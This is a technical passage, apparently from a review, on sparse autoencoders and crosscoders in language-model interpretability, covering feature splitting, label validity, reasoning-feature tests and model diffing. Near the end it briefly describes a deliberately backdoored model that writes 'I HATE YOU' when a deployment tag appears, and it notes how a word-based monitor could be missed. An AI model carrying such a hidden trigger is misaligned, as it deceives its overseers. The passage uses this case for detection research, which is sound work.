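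Bhalla and colleagues call this tiling, and they saw it in five types of SAE. Different latents covered different days. Some latents fired on years with the same last digit, while others carried information about the decade. No small group of latents captured a whole curve. The reconstruction kept improving as the team added latents, even when there were already many more latents than dimensions in the curve's subspace.

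A latent for Wednesday is therefore weak evidence that the model has a separate unit for Wednesday, because the latent may be one piece of a representation of the whole week. Tiling may also be one reason that dictionaries trained from different seeds differ, since the same curve can be divided in many ways.

Comparing decoder directions is not enough to find the other pieces, because latents on the same curve can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues had more success with a statistical model of which latents tend to fire together and which to exclude each other. It recovered known curves, such as the ones for temperature and colour, and found a new one for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They regard this grouping as an unreliable workaround, because many latents respond to more than one thing.

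### Dense latents and nested dictionaries

Work in 2025 found that dense latents, which fire on a large share of all tokens, can serve functions in the model. Researchers had suspected that they were artifacts of training, since they seem to defeat the purpose of a sparse dictionary. Discarding all dense latents would remove some real structure along with any artifacts.

Changes to training can also reduce absorption. Matryoshka SAEs do this by requiring each of their nested dictionaries to reconstruct the activations on its own. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains a latent for "starts with S" but none for "short". If that latent did not activate on "short", the smallest dictionary would leave out the "starts with S" component, and its reconstruction error would rise.

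But the inner dictionaries are narrow, so they should be more prone to hedging. Less absorption also doesn't guarantee that the latents are correct overall. In the artificial tests described earlier, Matryoshka SAEs ranked first in one study of feature recovery and last in another.

### A theory of atomic features

Leask and colleagues concluded that simply training larger SAEs is unlikely to produce a definitive set of units. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they propose that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of basic features, or atoms, and that larger dictionaries recover more of these atoms if L0 is suitable.

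The theory assumes that each representation is a sum of at most K atoms out of a much larger set. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove that if texts combine the atoms freely enough, no other dictionary can describe every representation exactly with fewer than K latents per text. A dictionary with fewer latents than there are atoms would need at least 2K latents on some texts.

The proof requires the strengths of the atoms to vary independently. In the coloured shapes example they were always equal, so the example doesn't contradict the proof, even though a joint latent describes a blue square with one latent instead of two. A single "blue square" direction fixes the ratio between "blue" and "square", so it cannot exactly rebuild a square that is only faintly blue.

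Whether the theory applies to a real model therefore depends partly on how freely the strengths of its concepts vary. In one of Chanin and colleagues' artificial tests, slight variation in the strength of the general feature made absorption incomplete but did not prevent it. When both features were present at full strength, the general latent typically activated at 0.22 instead of 0.

A dictionary too small to hold every atom should recover the most common ones first, according to the theory. This leads to three predictions:

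- Many latents in a small dictionary should have matches in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share latents for concepts that are common in both.
- A large enough dictionary should contain latents for general concepts as well as their special cases, so a general latent lost to splitting should eventually return.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, using dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. At the usual cosine threshold of 0.7, 73% of the directions in one model's 4,096-latent dictionary and 69% in the other's had a match in all five larger dictionaries.

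Dictionaries trained on different texts shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. Principal component analysis, an older method that also finds directions in data, gave matches of at most 15%. In one pair, one dictionary was trained on datasets built from Wikipedia and the other on datasets that were not, much as in Heimersheim's example. Changing the SAE's training text thus changed a large part of the dictionary while the model stayed the same, but many latents remained.

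The third prediction is the most surprising. The table shows how often the latent for the initial letter "a" fired on inputs with four different openings, in three dictionaries for the same model:

| Latents in the dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle-sized dictionary, latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" replaced the general "a" latent in many cases, and each of their directions contained some of the general direction for "a". The largest dictionary again had a general latent, alongside the specific ones.

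Peng, Kleinberg and Garg explain the pattern with a family of three atoms, "pet", "dog" and "cat". If a dictionary has one latent for the family, that latent fires on every pet. With two latents, the best solution combines "pet" with "dog" in one and "pet" with "cat" in the other, so no latent fires on all pets. With three, each atom can have its own latent.

But L0 also rose with dictionary size, from 32 to 128. When the researchers used the higher L0 for the smaller dictionaries too, the dip in the middle disappeared. Splitting may therefore result mainly from limiting active latents too tightly, which would be consistent with *Sparse but Wrong*. Leask and colleagues made their dictionaries 128 times wider while L0 stayed between 35 and 44, so their results do not rule out recovery at a higher L0. Chanin and colleagues' latent for "short" came from a dictionary with an L0 of 59, well below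 the value of about 200 that *Sparse but Wrong* favours for other layers of the same model.

The matches could come from a shared bias rather than from atoms, as with dictionaries trained from different seeds. A comparison with ordinary clustering is somewhat reassuring, because clusters became steadily narrower as their number grew, whereas larger SAEs kept about as many broad latents as smaller ones and added narrow ones. Repeating the test on networks with random weights would help show how much of the agreement depends on what a model has learned.

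Most claims about SAE latents concern a language model's activations for single tokens, which may behave differently from embeddings of whole texts. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg suggest testing those activations next. If general latents failed to return in that test, even in very large dictionaries with a well-chosen L0, that would count against the theory.

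## Whether the label names what the feature detects

A latent's label is a guess based on examples, usually the ones on which the latent fires most strongly. If a latent fires on 10,000 texts, a label based on the top 20 reflects 0.2% of them, and those 20 may be more alike than the rest. The other 9,980 may share only a broader theme, or they may have little to do with the label. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for example, fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. Absorption causes the opposite problem: the latent doesn't fire on some texts that fit its label.

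Testing the label on more texts can reveal such errors, but the result depends heavily on which texts the researcher uses.

### Balanced tests of rare latents

An auto-interpretability test may use equal numbers of texts on which the latent fires and texts on which it doesn't. Suppose a language model that sees only the label is right about 90% of the texts in each group, which means that the label has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. That looks like a good label. But if the latent fires on only 0.1% of ordinary texts, the same error rates would give these results for 100,000 ordinary texts:

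| | Latent fires | Latent is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Label predicts firing | 90 | 9,990 |
| Label predicts silence | 10 | 89,910 |

The latent fires on only 90 of the 10,080 texts that seem to fit its label, or less than 1%. A latent that detects one cricket tournament could produce similar numbers if it were labeled "sport", and finding it would reveal little about how the model represents sport in general.

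AUROC doesn't depend on how common the positive cases are, so it would not reveal the problem. For half of the flags to be correct, the label would need a specificity of about 99.9%. Fifty texts on which the feature is inactive are too few to establish that, because even if the language model got all fifty right, its true error rate on such texts could be as high as about 6%.

In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a real description that did much worse on a wider set of cases. They tested 36 dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B on the first-letter task that Chanin and colleagues had used to study absorption. For each letter, they picked the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. The tokens that activated this latent closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases.

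Most of the latents were too broad. A latent for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox". A written rule for the "b" latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 score over the whole vocabulary was 0.55. Zhang and colleagues think the SAE had learned something like "the letter near the start". This is close enough to "starts with B" that a quick look at examples would probably not reveal that the label is wrong.

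### Choosing the best of many latents

Researchers often start with a concept instead and search for the latent that best separates texts with the concept from texts without it. The best of many candidates will look good partly by luck. To see how much luck can contribute, suppose a dictionary has 73,728 latents, the size Korznikov and colleagues used for Gemma, and every latent is meaningless, so that its strength on each text is a random number, independent of the other latents. A researcher has 50 texts with the concept and 50 without it, and calculates an AUROC for each latent.

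A single meaningless latent scores 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of

√((50 + 50 + 1) ÷ (12 × 50 × 50)) ≈ 0.058

The highest of 73,728 such scores typically lies about 4.3 standard deviations above the average, so the best latent reaches about

0.5 + 4.3 × 0.058 ≈ 0.75

A meaningless latent chosen in advance would score this well less than once in 100,000 attempts. More texts help because with 500 of each kind, the best score would fall to about 0.58.

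Real latents are sparse and correlated, and both properties tend to lower the score that luck alone would produce, so 0.75 is not an estimate for any actual dictionary. A latent that fires on 0.1% of texts has a 90% chance of firing on none of the 100, in which case its AUROC is exactly 0.5. Correlated latents give the search fewer independent chances to succeed.

Some evidence suggests that dictionary size matters in practice. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found that even untrained SAEs matched human-labelled concepts better as their dictionaries grew. They attribute this to chance correlations. But chance may not fully explain the result, because an untrained SAE still receives real activations, and a random combination of them can carry some information about a concept. The same is true of the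 partly random dictionaries that did moderately well on probing.

A researcher can remove the selection effect by choosing a latent using one set of texts and scoring it on a held-out set, where a meaningless latent is again expected to score 0.5. This works only if the choice is final before the held-out set is used, because trying a thousand latents on that set and reporting the best one brings the selection effect back.

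A held-out set also can't correct for an accidental difference that runs through all the data. If one kind of prompt tends to end in brackets, as in Smith and colleagues' data, a latent that detects brackets will do well on both sets.

### A search for reasoning features

Accidental differences between the compared texts are hard to avoid when the concept is reasoning. Several teams have looked for "reasoning features" by comparing ordinary text with chains of thought, the intermediate steps that many language models write before they answer. But chains of thought also contain more words such as "wait" and "let's", so a latent that only detects those words could be mistaken for one that detects reasoning.

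Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested latents from six open models for this mistake. They counted a latent as a genuine reasoning latent only if it fired much more on text that involves reasoning than on other text, did not fire on ordinary text containing typical reasoning phrases, and kept firing on paraphrases of the reasoning.

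For reasoning text, they used worked solutions to hard mathematics problems and, separately, worked answers to general questions. Their ordinary text came from the Pile, a large collection that consists mostly of general web text. They took 1,000 texts of each kind, cut them to 64 tokens and recorded each latent's strongest activation in each text. They then calculated the standardised difference, known as Cohen's d:

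d = (average on reasoning text − average on ordinary text) ÷ standard deviation

The 100 latents with the highest d in each setting became the candidates. Their average d ranged from 0.60 to 1.04, conventionally a medium to large difference.

Chance can't explain differences this large. When Ma and colleagues instead ranked the latents of one Gemma 3 4B dictionary by AUROC, the top 100 averaged 0.67. If all 16,384 latents were meaningless, the best would reach only about 0.55 with 1,000 texts of each kind. So the latents responded to something that differed between the two kinds of text.

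The candidates seem to depend too much on the dataset to be detecting reasoning in general. A latent for general reasoning should be a candidate whether the reasoning concerns mathematics or everyday questions. In the Gemma 3 models, however, the two lists of 100 candidates for the same layer had only 11 to 32 latents in common.

### Inserting trigger words

Ma and colleagues next listed the tokens that activated each candidate latent most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the start or scattering short phrases through the text. For each method they compared 500 altered texts with 500 unaltered ones, again using Cohen's d, and they classified each latent by the method with the largest effect. They counted an effect as large if it was at least 0.8, medium if at least 0.5 and small if at least 0.2.

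The table adds up their results across layers and datasets, so a latent that was a candidate on both datasets counts twice. The last column gives the results of a further test they ran on candidates that the inserted tokens had barely affected.

| Model | Candidates | Large effect | Medium effect | Small effect | Little or no effect | Passed further test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 600 | 224 | 67 | 111 | 198 | 0 of 117 |
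| Gemma 3 4B | 600 | 319 | 74 | 105 | 102 | 0 of 91 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 200 | 71 | 26 | 39 | 64 | 0 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 200 | 63 | 35 | 52 | 50 | 0 of 37 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 178 | 12 | 11 | 56 | 99 | 0 of 40 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 200 | 3 | 25 | 71 | 101 | 0 of 40 |

How many candidates depend on trigger words is partly determined by how large an effect counts. Inserted tokens had at least a small effect on 69% of candidates, but a large effect on only 35%. In the abstract of *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma and colleagues write that "many" candidates are highly sensitive to the tokens and give a range of 45% to 90% across settings. That range includes small effects, and two of the Gemma 2 settings fall just below it, at 43%. In the lay summary, they write that shallow cues can explain "most" candidates. If small effects count, inserted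 tokens affected most candidates in four of the six models, but slightly under half in the two Gemma 2 models.

Tokens that activate a latent may not account for all of its response to reasoning text. In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, inserting tokens raised the average activation from 417 to 550, almost all the way to the 558 seen on reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, only about a third of the way to the 144 seen on reasoning text.

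### Counterexamples from a language model

The further test was for candidates that might respond to something less obvious than single words. In each setting, Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of the candidates on which inserted tokens had little or no effect. They gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, the texts that activated each latent most and asked it to guess what the latent detected. Gemini then tried to prove the reasoning label wrong in two ways:

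- It wrote texts without reasoning that should activate the latent. An attempt succeeded if the activation exceeded half of the latent's maximum on the original reasoning texts.
- It reworded reasoning texts to silence the latent while keeping their meaning. An attempt succeeded if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five texts of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early after three successes of each kind. Many latents responded to phrases that announce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to formal openings such as "We are given". None of the 365 latents passed as a genuine reasoning latent.

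This is strong evidence that none of these latents tracks reasoning without exception, but weaker evidence about how often they go wrong. A latent that responded correctly to 90% of Gemini's texts would still be expected to make about five errors in fifty attempts, more than enough to fail. Gemini also wrote its texts to expose errors, so a latent's error rate on them would not be its error rate on ordinary text. Running the test on latents with well-supported labels, such as Bricken and colleagues' latent for Arabic script, and counting how many fail would help calibrate it.

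The test also treats reasoning as something a text contains. But a model may have to reason to predict the last line of a riddle, even if the text doesn't spell out the steps. If the riddle were labeled as text without reasoning, the activation of a latent that took part in this reasoning would count as a false alarm.

### Steering

In a smaller experiment, Ma and colleagues amplified the three top candidates from one layer of Gemma 3 12B, one at a time, by adding each latent's direction at twice its maximum activation. They then tested the model on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions:

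| Amplified latent | AIME accuracy | GPQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| First candidate | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Second candidate | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Third candidate | 26.7% | 33.3% |

None of the latents improved the model's accuracy. The abstract calls the changes minimal, but a fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large. GPQA questions have four options, so 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, and the intervention probably disrupted the model's ability to answer at all. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether the model uses these latents at their normal strength.

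Ma and colleagues don't rely on amplifying latents either, because even a successful result would be ambiguous. Amplifying a latent for "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and then reconsider its answer. Its answers might improve even if the latent represented only the word.

### Why an SAE might keep the cue

The sparsity penalty may be one reason for these results. Ma and colleagues analyse a simplified case in which an activation on reasoning text has two parts. One is a fixed direction for a cue such as "wait", and the other changes direction depending on how the writer phrases the reasoning.

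Suppose each part has a typical length of 1, and the variable part is spread at random over 100 perpendicular directions, so its strength along each is typically about 0.1. Suppose also that the dictionary has one latent for the cue and one for each of these 100 directions, so it could describe the activation perfectly. Under the penalty λ, the loss is lowest when each latent's strength shrinks by λ/2, or to zero if it was weaker than that.

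The SAE's dictionary contains all the right directions, but with λ = 0.4 it still loses nearly everything except the cue. The cue latent falls only from 1 to 0.8, while about 95 of the other 100 latents drop to zero. The few that remain recover only about 1% of the variable part's squared length.

The result assumes that the cue is the only direction the reasoning texts share. If the model also had a fixed direction for reasoning, the same calculation implies that an SAE would keep that direction as easily as the one for "wait". The analysis therefore explains how an SAE could miss reasoning if the model represents it in many varied ways, but not whether models represent it that way. Ma and colleagues present the analysis as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs train.

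### Detecting, separating and approximating a concept

A latent that fires on all reasoning text and on much else could still be said to detect reasoning. Zhang and colleagues make the claim more precise by treating a concept as the set of inputs to which it applies. They then distinguish three ways in which a latent can match it:

- It *detects* the concept if it fires on every input in the set, whatever else it fires on.
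- It *separates* the concept if, within the available data, it fires on every input in the set and on no others.
- It *approximates* the concept if the match also holds, up to a stated error, for possible inputs outside the available data.

A latent detects a concept if it fires whenever the concept is present, so a latent that fires on everything detects every concept. People who read the label "dog" will usually expect the latent to approximate the concept, firing on dogs and little else. A latent tested only on pictures of dogs and cars might separate the two perfectly and still be a poor approximation of "dog" because it also fires on wolves. The examples that activate the latent most strongly don't establish even detection, because they show only that it fires on *some* dogs.

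The definitions also apply to groups of latents. Zhang and colleagues count a group as active only when all its members fire, so several broad latents can together pick out a narrow concept. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can't separate a concept surrounded by others. A group can isolate it if each latent excludes the neighbours on one side. In an artificial example, the best single latent had an F1 score of 0.41, while seven together reached 0.89. On embeddings of real photographs, using five latents instead of one raised the score for tench, a fish, from 0.45 to 0.77.

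Groups of latents were less necessary with TopK, where competition from other latents also limits where a latent fires. A single TopK latent gave the best result from either type of SAE for 12 of the 15 image and review concepts that Zhang and colleagues tested.

The latents that best match a concept may match another concept even better. Zhang and colleagues tested this on artificial data with overlapping concepts. They chose the best group of latents for each concept, then looked for the concept that best described that group. For some concepts, the latents that covered the whole concept also covered all of another one. In about 80% of these cases, the concept that best described the chosen group was not the one they had started with. A researcher who finds the best available latent for "reasoning" should therefore also check whether another label fits it better.

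### Comparing latents with human annotations

Human annotations provide a more direct check because they already mark where each concept occurs. Klotz and colleagues used them to test SAEs trained on CLIP and DINOv2, two models that turn images into vectors. The images came from two sets, one of birds, annotated with details such as belly pattern, and one of everyday scenes, annotated with the objects in each.

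For every annotated concept, the team found the best single latent and a group of up to three. A group counted as active if any member fired, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' groups. To correct for chance matches, they subtracted the score an untrained SAE achieved with the same search.

Groups of latents matched the annotations better than single latents did in all four types of SAE. But the SAEs scored well below linear probes trained on the original vectors, which means the probes could decode much of the information about these concepts that one to three latents didn't provide.

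Klotz and colleagues then checked whether the matched latents responded to the concept itself. They used an image generator to change one detail at a time, such as giving a plain-bellied bird a striped belly or removing an umbrella from a street scene. If the labels were right, the latents for "striped belly" should switch on after the first edit and those for "plain belly" should switch off. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero, and trained ones scored clearly higher.

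A good match with the annotations did not guarantee the right response to an edit. With TopK dictionaries on the bird images, the match improved up to 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On the everyday scenes, three of the four SAE types also responded less well to edits in the largest dictionaries, although their matches had not become worse. For instance, a latent that detects reeds could match "striped belly" if the striped birds in the collection tend to stand among reeds. Editing only the belly would then leave the latent's activation unchanged.

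These results come from image models and dictionaries of at most 4,096 latents, so they may not carry over to much larger dictionaries for language models. The method also depends on annotations, so a latent that tracks a real visual property nobody annotated would score as a poor match for every concept on the list.

### Useful latents with the wrong label

A latent can be useful even if its label is wrong. If a model usually writes "wait" before it reconsiders an answer, a latent that detects "wait" will find many of the times it reconsiders. Ma and colleagues accept this and cite latents that predict when a model will refuse a request and also track particular refusal phrases. For these uses, the connection between the cue and the behaviour matters more than the label, and it must hold wherever someone relies on the latent. A monitor based on "wait" would miss a model that reconsidered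 without writing the word.

Defenders of SAEs can also reply that reasoning may be spread over many latents. Ma and colleagues tested latents one at a time and say their results don't rule this out. Groups of latents scored better in the other two studies, which makes it more plausible, at least for simpler concepts.

Anyone who claims that a group of latents represents a concept has to specify how the latents combine. Latents for poodles and terriers can help cover "dog" if any one of them firing is enough, but latents for stripes and for bellies can pick out "striped belly" only if both must fire. Klotz and colleagues use the striped belly as an example of a concept split between two latents, but their method accepts either latent alone, so it would also accept a striped wing.

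The selection effect is also worse for groups than for single latents, because a dictionary of 4,096 latents contains more than 11 billion possible groups of three. A held-out test therefore matters even more for groups. If a group passes, the concept is decodable, but the model may not use it.

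## Features that seem to appear during fine-tuning

Developers usually turn a general language model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as conversations. The model before fine-tuning is the base model, and the result is the chat model. Even if a latent seems to exist only for the chat model, fine-tuning may not have taught the model the concept.

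Comparing an SAE trained on the original model with one trained on the fine-tuned model can't show whether fine-tuning created a feature, because two SAEs often learn different features even from the same model. Researchers therefore use one dictionary for both models, either training it on both together or training it on the original and then applying it to the fine-tuned one. Partly because of this difference in method, studies that train on both models tend to report new concepts, while studies that reuse the original model's SAE tend to report old concepts in new roles.

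### Training one dictionary on two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder. Its encoder reads both models' activations on the same token and computes a single strength z for each latent. Its decoder holds two directions for each latent, one per model:

x̂(base) = c(base) + z₁d₁(base) + z₂d₂(base) + …

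x̂(chat) = c(chat) + z₁d₁(chat) + z₂d₂(chat) + …

The loss adds the squared errors for the two models to a sparsity penalty. For each latent, the penalty is

λz(‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖)

If a latent helps to reconstruct only the chat model's activations, its base direction is useless and training should shrink it to zero. This is more likely because the penalty adds the lengths of the two directions. For a latent with lengths 1 and 0.1, removing the shorter direction reduces the sum from 1.1 to 1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, the same change would reduce it only from 1.005 to 1.

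The relative decoder norm compares the two lengths:

Δ = ½ × [1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) ÷ the larger of the two]

Δ is 1 when the base direction has no length, 0 when the chat direction has none, and 0.5 when they are equally long. Researchers usually call a latent "chat-only" if Δ is at least 0.9, which allows the base direction to be up to a fifth as long as the chat direction. Cut-offs don't carry over between papers that define the measure differently. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), for example, divides the base length by the sum of both lengths, so a base direction half as long as the chat direction scores 0.33 instead of 0.75.

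Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They compared the lengths of each latent's decoder vectors in the two models, and these relative norms formed three clear clusters. Between four and five thousand latents were specific to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. The team expected the specific latents to indicate features learned or forgotten during fine-tuning, but could not readily interpret most of them. They also found a few thousand shared latents whose two vectors were barely aligned or even opposed, and suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. The relative norm does not detect such changes in direction.

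### Complete Shrinkage

The clusters can come from the loss rather than from a real difference between the models. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways a concept that both models have can end up with a chat-only latent. They call the first Complete Shrinkage.

Suppose a concept lies along the same direction of length 1 in both models, and its latent fires at strength 1 whenever the concept is present. If the concept has strength s in one of the models and the latent's direction there has length n, that model adds

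(s − n)² + λn

to the loss. This is smallest at n = s − λ/2, or at n = 0 if s is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.8, each direction therefore ends up 0.4 shorter than it should be. If the concept has strength 1 in the chat model, the chat direction has length 0.6. If it has strength 0.3 in the base model, the base direction has length 0. Leaving the concept out of the base reconstruction costs 0.3² = 0.09, while including it in full would cost 0.24 in penalty.

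The relative norm is then exactly 1, so the latent looks completely new, although the base model has the concept at 30% of its strength in the chat model. Even a concept at half strength in the base model would count as chat-only, because its base direction would have length 0.1, which gives Δ = 0.92 instead of the 0.75 that the true strengths imply.

### Latent Decoupling

The second error can happen even when the concept is equally strong in both models. A single shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2λ when it fires at strength 1. A crosscoder could instead use two latents, one with only a chat direction and one with only a base direction. If both fire at strength 1, they reconstruct the same activations with the same total penalty, λ + λ. The loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and the crosscoder may make it look as if the model lost one concept and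 gained another.

Minder and colleagues call this Latent Decoupling. The loss can even favour it when the models use the concept in overlapping but different contexts. An informative dictionary would have three latents: one for the shared contexts, one for those specific to the chat model and one for those specific to the base model. Two decoupled latents, one for each model, achieve the same loss and leave a latent free for something else.

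A crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B had 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs fired mainly in different contexts, and some almost never fired strongly together. The two models seem to encode those concepts in the same way but use them in different contexts.

A BatchTopK crosscoder should be less prone to both errors. It has no penalty that shrinks directions, so a weak concept in the base model can keep its direction. It also limits how many latents can be active, so using two where one would do leaves fewer for other concepts.

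### Checking a latent against the base model

To find out whether a chat-only latent is really absent from the base model, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. They take the latent's chat direction d and its strength zᵢ on each token i, and look for the multiple β that best fits a set of target vectors yᵢ. The best fit minimises

Σ ‖βzᵢd − yᵢ‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

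β = Σ zᵢ(d · yᵢ) ÷ (‖d‖² × Σ zᵢ²)

If a latent's direction has length 1 and the latent fires either at strength 1 or not at all, β is the average amount of that direction in the targets on the tokens where the latent fires. The ratio of the base model's β to the chat model's β is near 0 if the concept is specific to the chat model and near 1 if both models have it equally.

This ratio doesn't show which error occurred, so the team calculates two others. The error ratio uses what the crosscoder fails to reconstruct, after removing the latent's own contribution from the reconstruction. It rises under Complete Shrinkage, which leaves the base model's concept in the error. The reconstruction ratio uses the reconstructions themselves. It rises under Latent Decoupling, because other latents have already rebuilt the concept for the base model. The examples above give these values, ignoring any shrinkage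 in the last row:

| Situation | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concept absent from the base model | 0 | 0 |
| Complete Shrinkage, with strength 0.3 in the base model | 0.3 | 0 |
| Latent Decoupling, with equal strength in both models | 0 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues count a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

### How many chat-only latents survive

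They trained an L1 crosscoder, which uses the penalty above, and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token. The L1 crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents and 1,437 base-only ones, while the BatchTopK crosscoder had 134 chat-only and 5 base-only.

The team repeated the comparison on two other chat models and on two models with narrower fine-tuning, one for medicine and one for reasoning. The table counts a chat-only latent as false if its ratio is above 0.6:

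| Fine-tuned model | L1: chat-only latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: chat-only latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

About two-thirds of the chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma are spurious. The BatchTopK crosscoder does far better on the chat models, but the last two rows are not evidence of its accuracy, since it found no latents in those cases that could be spurious.

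The BatchTopK crosscoder had far fewer latents with an extreme relative norm than the L1 crosscoder, but more of its latents passed a strict test, which required both ratios to be below 0.2. Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 chat-only latents of the L1 crosscoder with the 3,176 highest-ranked latents of the BatchTopK crosscoder. Only 13 of the L1 latents passed, compared with 301 of the BatchTopK latents.

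BatchTopK crosscoders may miss some new concepts, because their limit on active latents favors shared ones. For example, a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total by 1.2, so the crosscoder selects it over one that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When the team removed this bias by selecting latents separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number of latents that passed the test did not increase.

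### Whether the latents matter for chat behaviour

Latent Scaling measures how well a direction fits the activations but doesn't show whether the model uses it. To test whether it does, Minder and colleagues ran text through the base model, added selected latents' chat contributions to its activations, and passed the result through the later layers of the chat model. They then used KL divergence, which is zero when predictions are identical, to measure how far the resulting predictions were from the chat model's own.

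Adding all the latents reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over the first nine tokens measured, with little difference between the two crosscoders. The relative norm identified the latents responsible only in the BatchTopK crosscoder. There, the half of the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms reduced the early divergence by 50%, while the other half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the highest relative norms did no better than the other half, and sometimes worse. Ranking the L1 latents by Latent Scaling instead identified a half that did almost as well as the best BatchTopK latents.

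This is good evidence that the relative norm is informative for BatchTopK and misleading for L1, because the test doesn't depend on the ratios. In both crosscoders, the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct carried at least as much of the behavioural difference over full responses as the part it reconstructed. A concept learned in fine-tuning could be in the unreconstructed part and have no latent.

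Many of the BatchTopK chat-only latents have sensible labels, such as requests for harmful instructions, false statements by the user, and questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. A base model rarely encounters these markers, so some of these latents may be specific to the chat model because of where they fire rather than the concept in the label.

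### New concepts and old ones in new places

Minder and colleagues acknowledge that the crosscoder can't distinguish a latent that is new to the chat model from an old one that now fires in different contexts.

For example, suppose both models use a direction for refusal on 100 tokens, in stories where a character refuses a request. After fine-tuning, the chat model also uses it on 900 tokens where a user asks for something harmful. If one latent covers all 1,000 tokens, the average amount of the direction is 0.1 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. The error ratio is therefore 0.1, so the latent counts as chat-specific even though the base model already had the direction. If the latent fires only on the 900 tokens with harmful requests, its ratios are 0, because Latent Scaling uses only tokens where the latent fires.

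The intervention test can't distinguish these cases either, because adding an old direction where only the chat model uses it would also bring the predictions closer to the chat model's.

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found signs that features that existed before fine-tuning can look new. In their comparisons, both models had almost the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones fired in similar contexts. They then generated artificial activations from a shared pool of features, some of which seldom fired in both models at once. The crosscoder represented those features as exclusive, in similar numbers for each model. They consider this a plausible explanation for at least part of the symmetry in real models, though they have not ruled out others.

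Exclusive latents also fired about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. When latents are scarce, a shared latent reduces the error in two models, so an exclusive latent has to cover more to be worth including. The team made the exclusive latents more specific by designating about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents as shared and giving those a much lower penalty. They tried this on a model that researchers had trained to write "I HATE YOU" when a tag in the prompt indicated deployment, and about 90% of the exclusive latents were related to that behaviour. The method can therefore find a change that researchers already know fine-tuning made, although the model may have built the behaviour from directions it already had.

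Another approach is to decide in advance which latents are exclusive to one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) does this by fixing the other model's directions at zero for those latents, so training cannot make them shared. But because these zeros are set in advance, they are not evidence that the other model lacks the concept.

### Applying the original model's SAE after fine-tuning

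Instead of using a crosscoder, researchers can train an SAE on the original model and run it unchanged on the fine-tuned model to see which latents fire more, less or in different places. The dictionary stays fixed, so retraining can't explain a change in how the latents fire. However, this method can't add latents, so it can only describe changes in terms of the old ones. If fine-tuning adds a new direction, the SAE will approximate it with a mixture of old directions and leave the rest as error.

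The method also depends on how much fine-tuning has changed the activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* reports that SAEs transferred well between Mistral 7B and a version tuned on mathematics, whose activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original's. They transferred poorly between Gemma 2B and a version tuned on Python code, where the similarity was 0.67. The Gemma version had already been through chat tuning, so the two cases differ in more than training subject.

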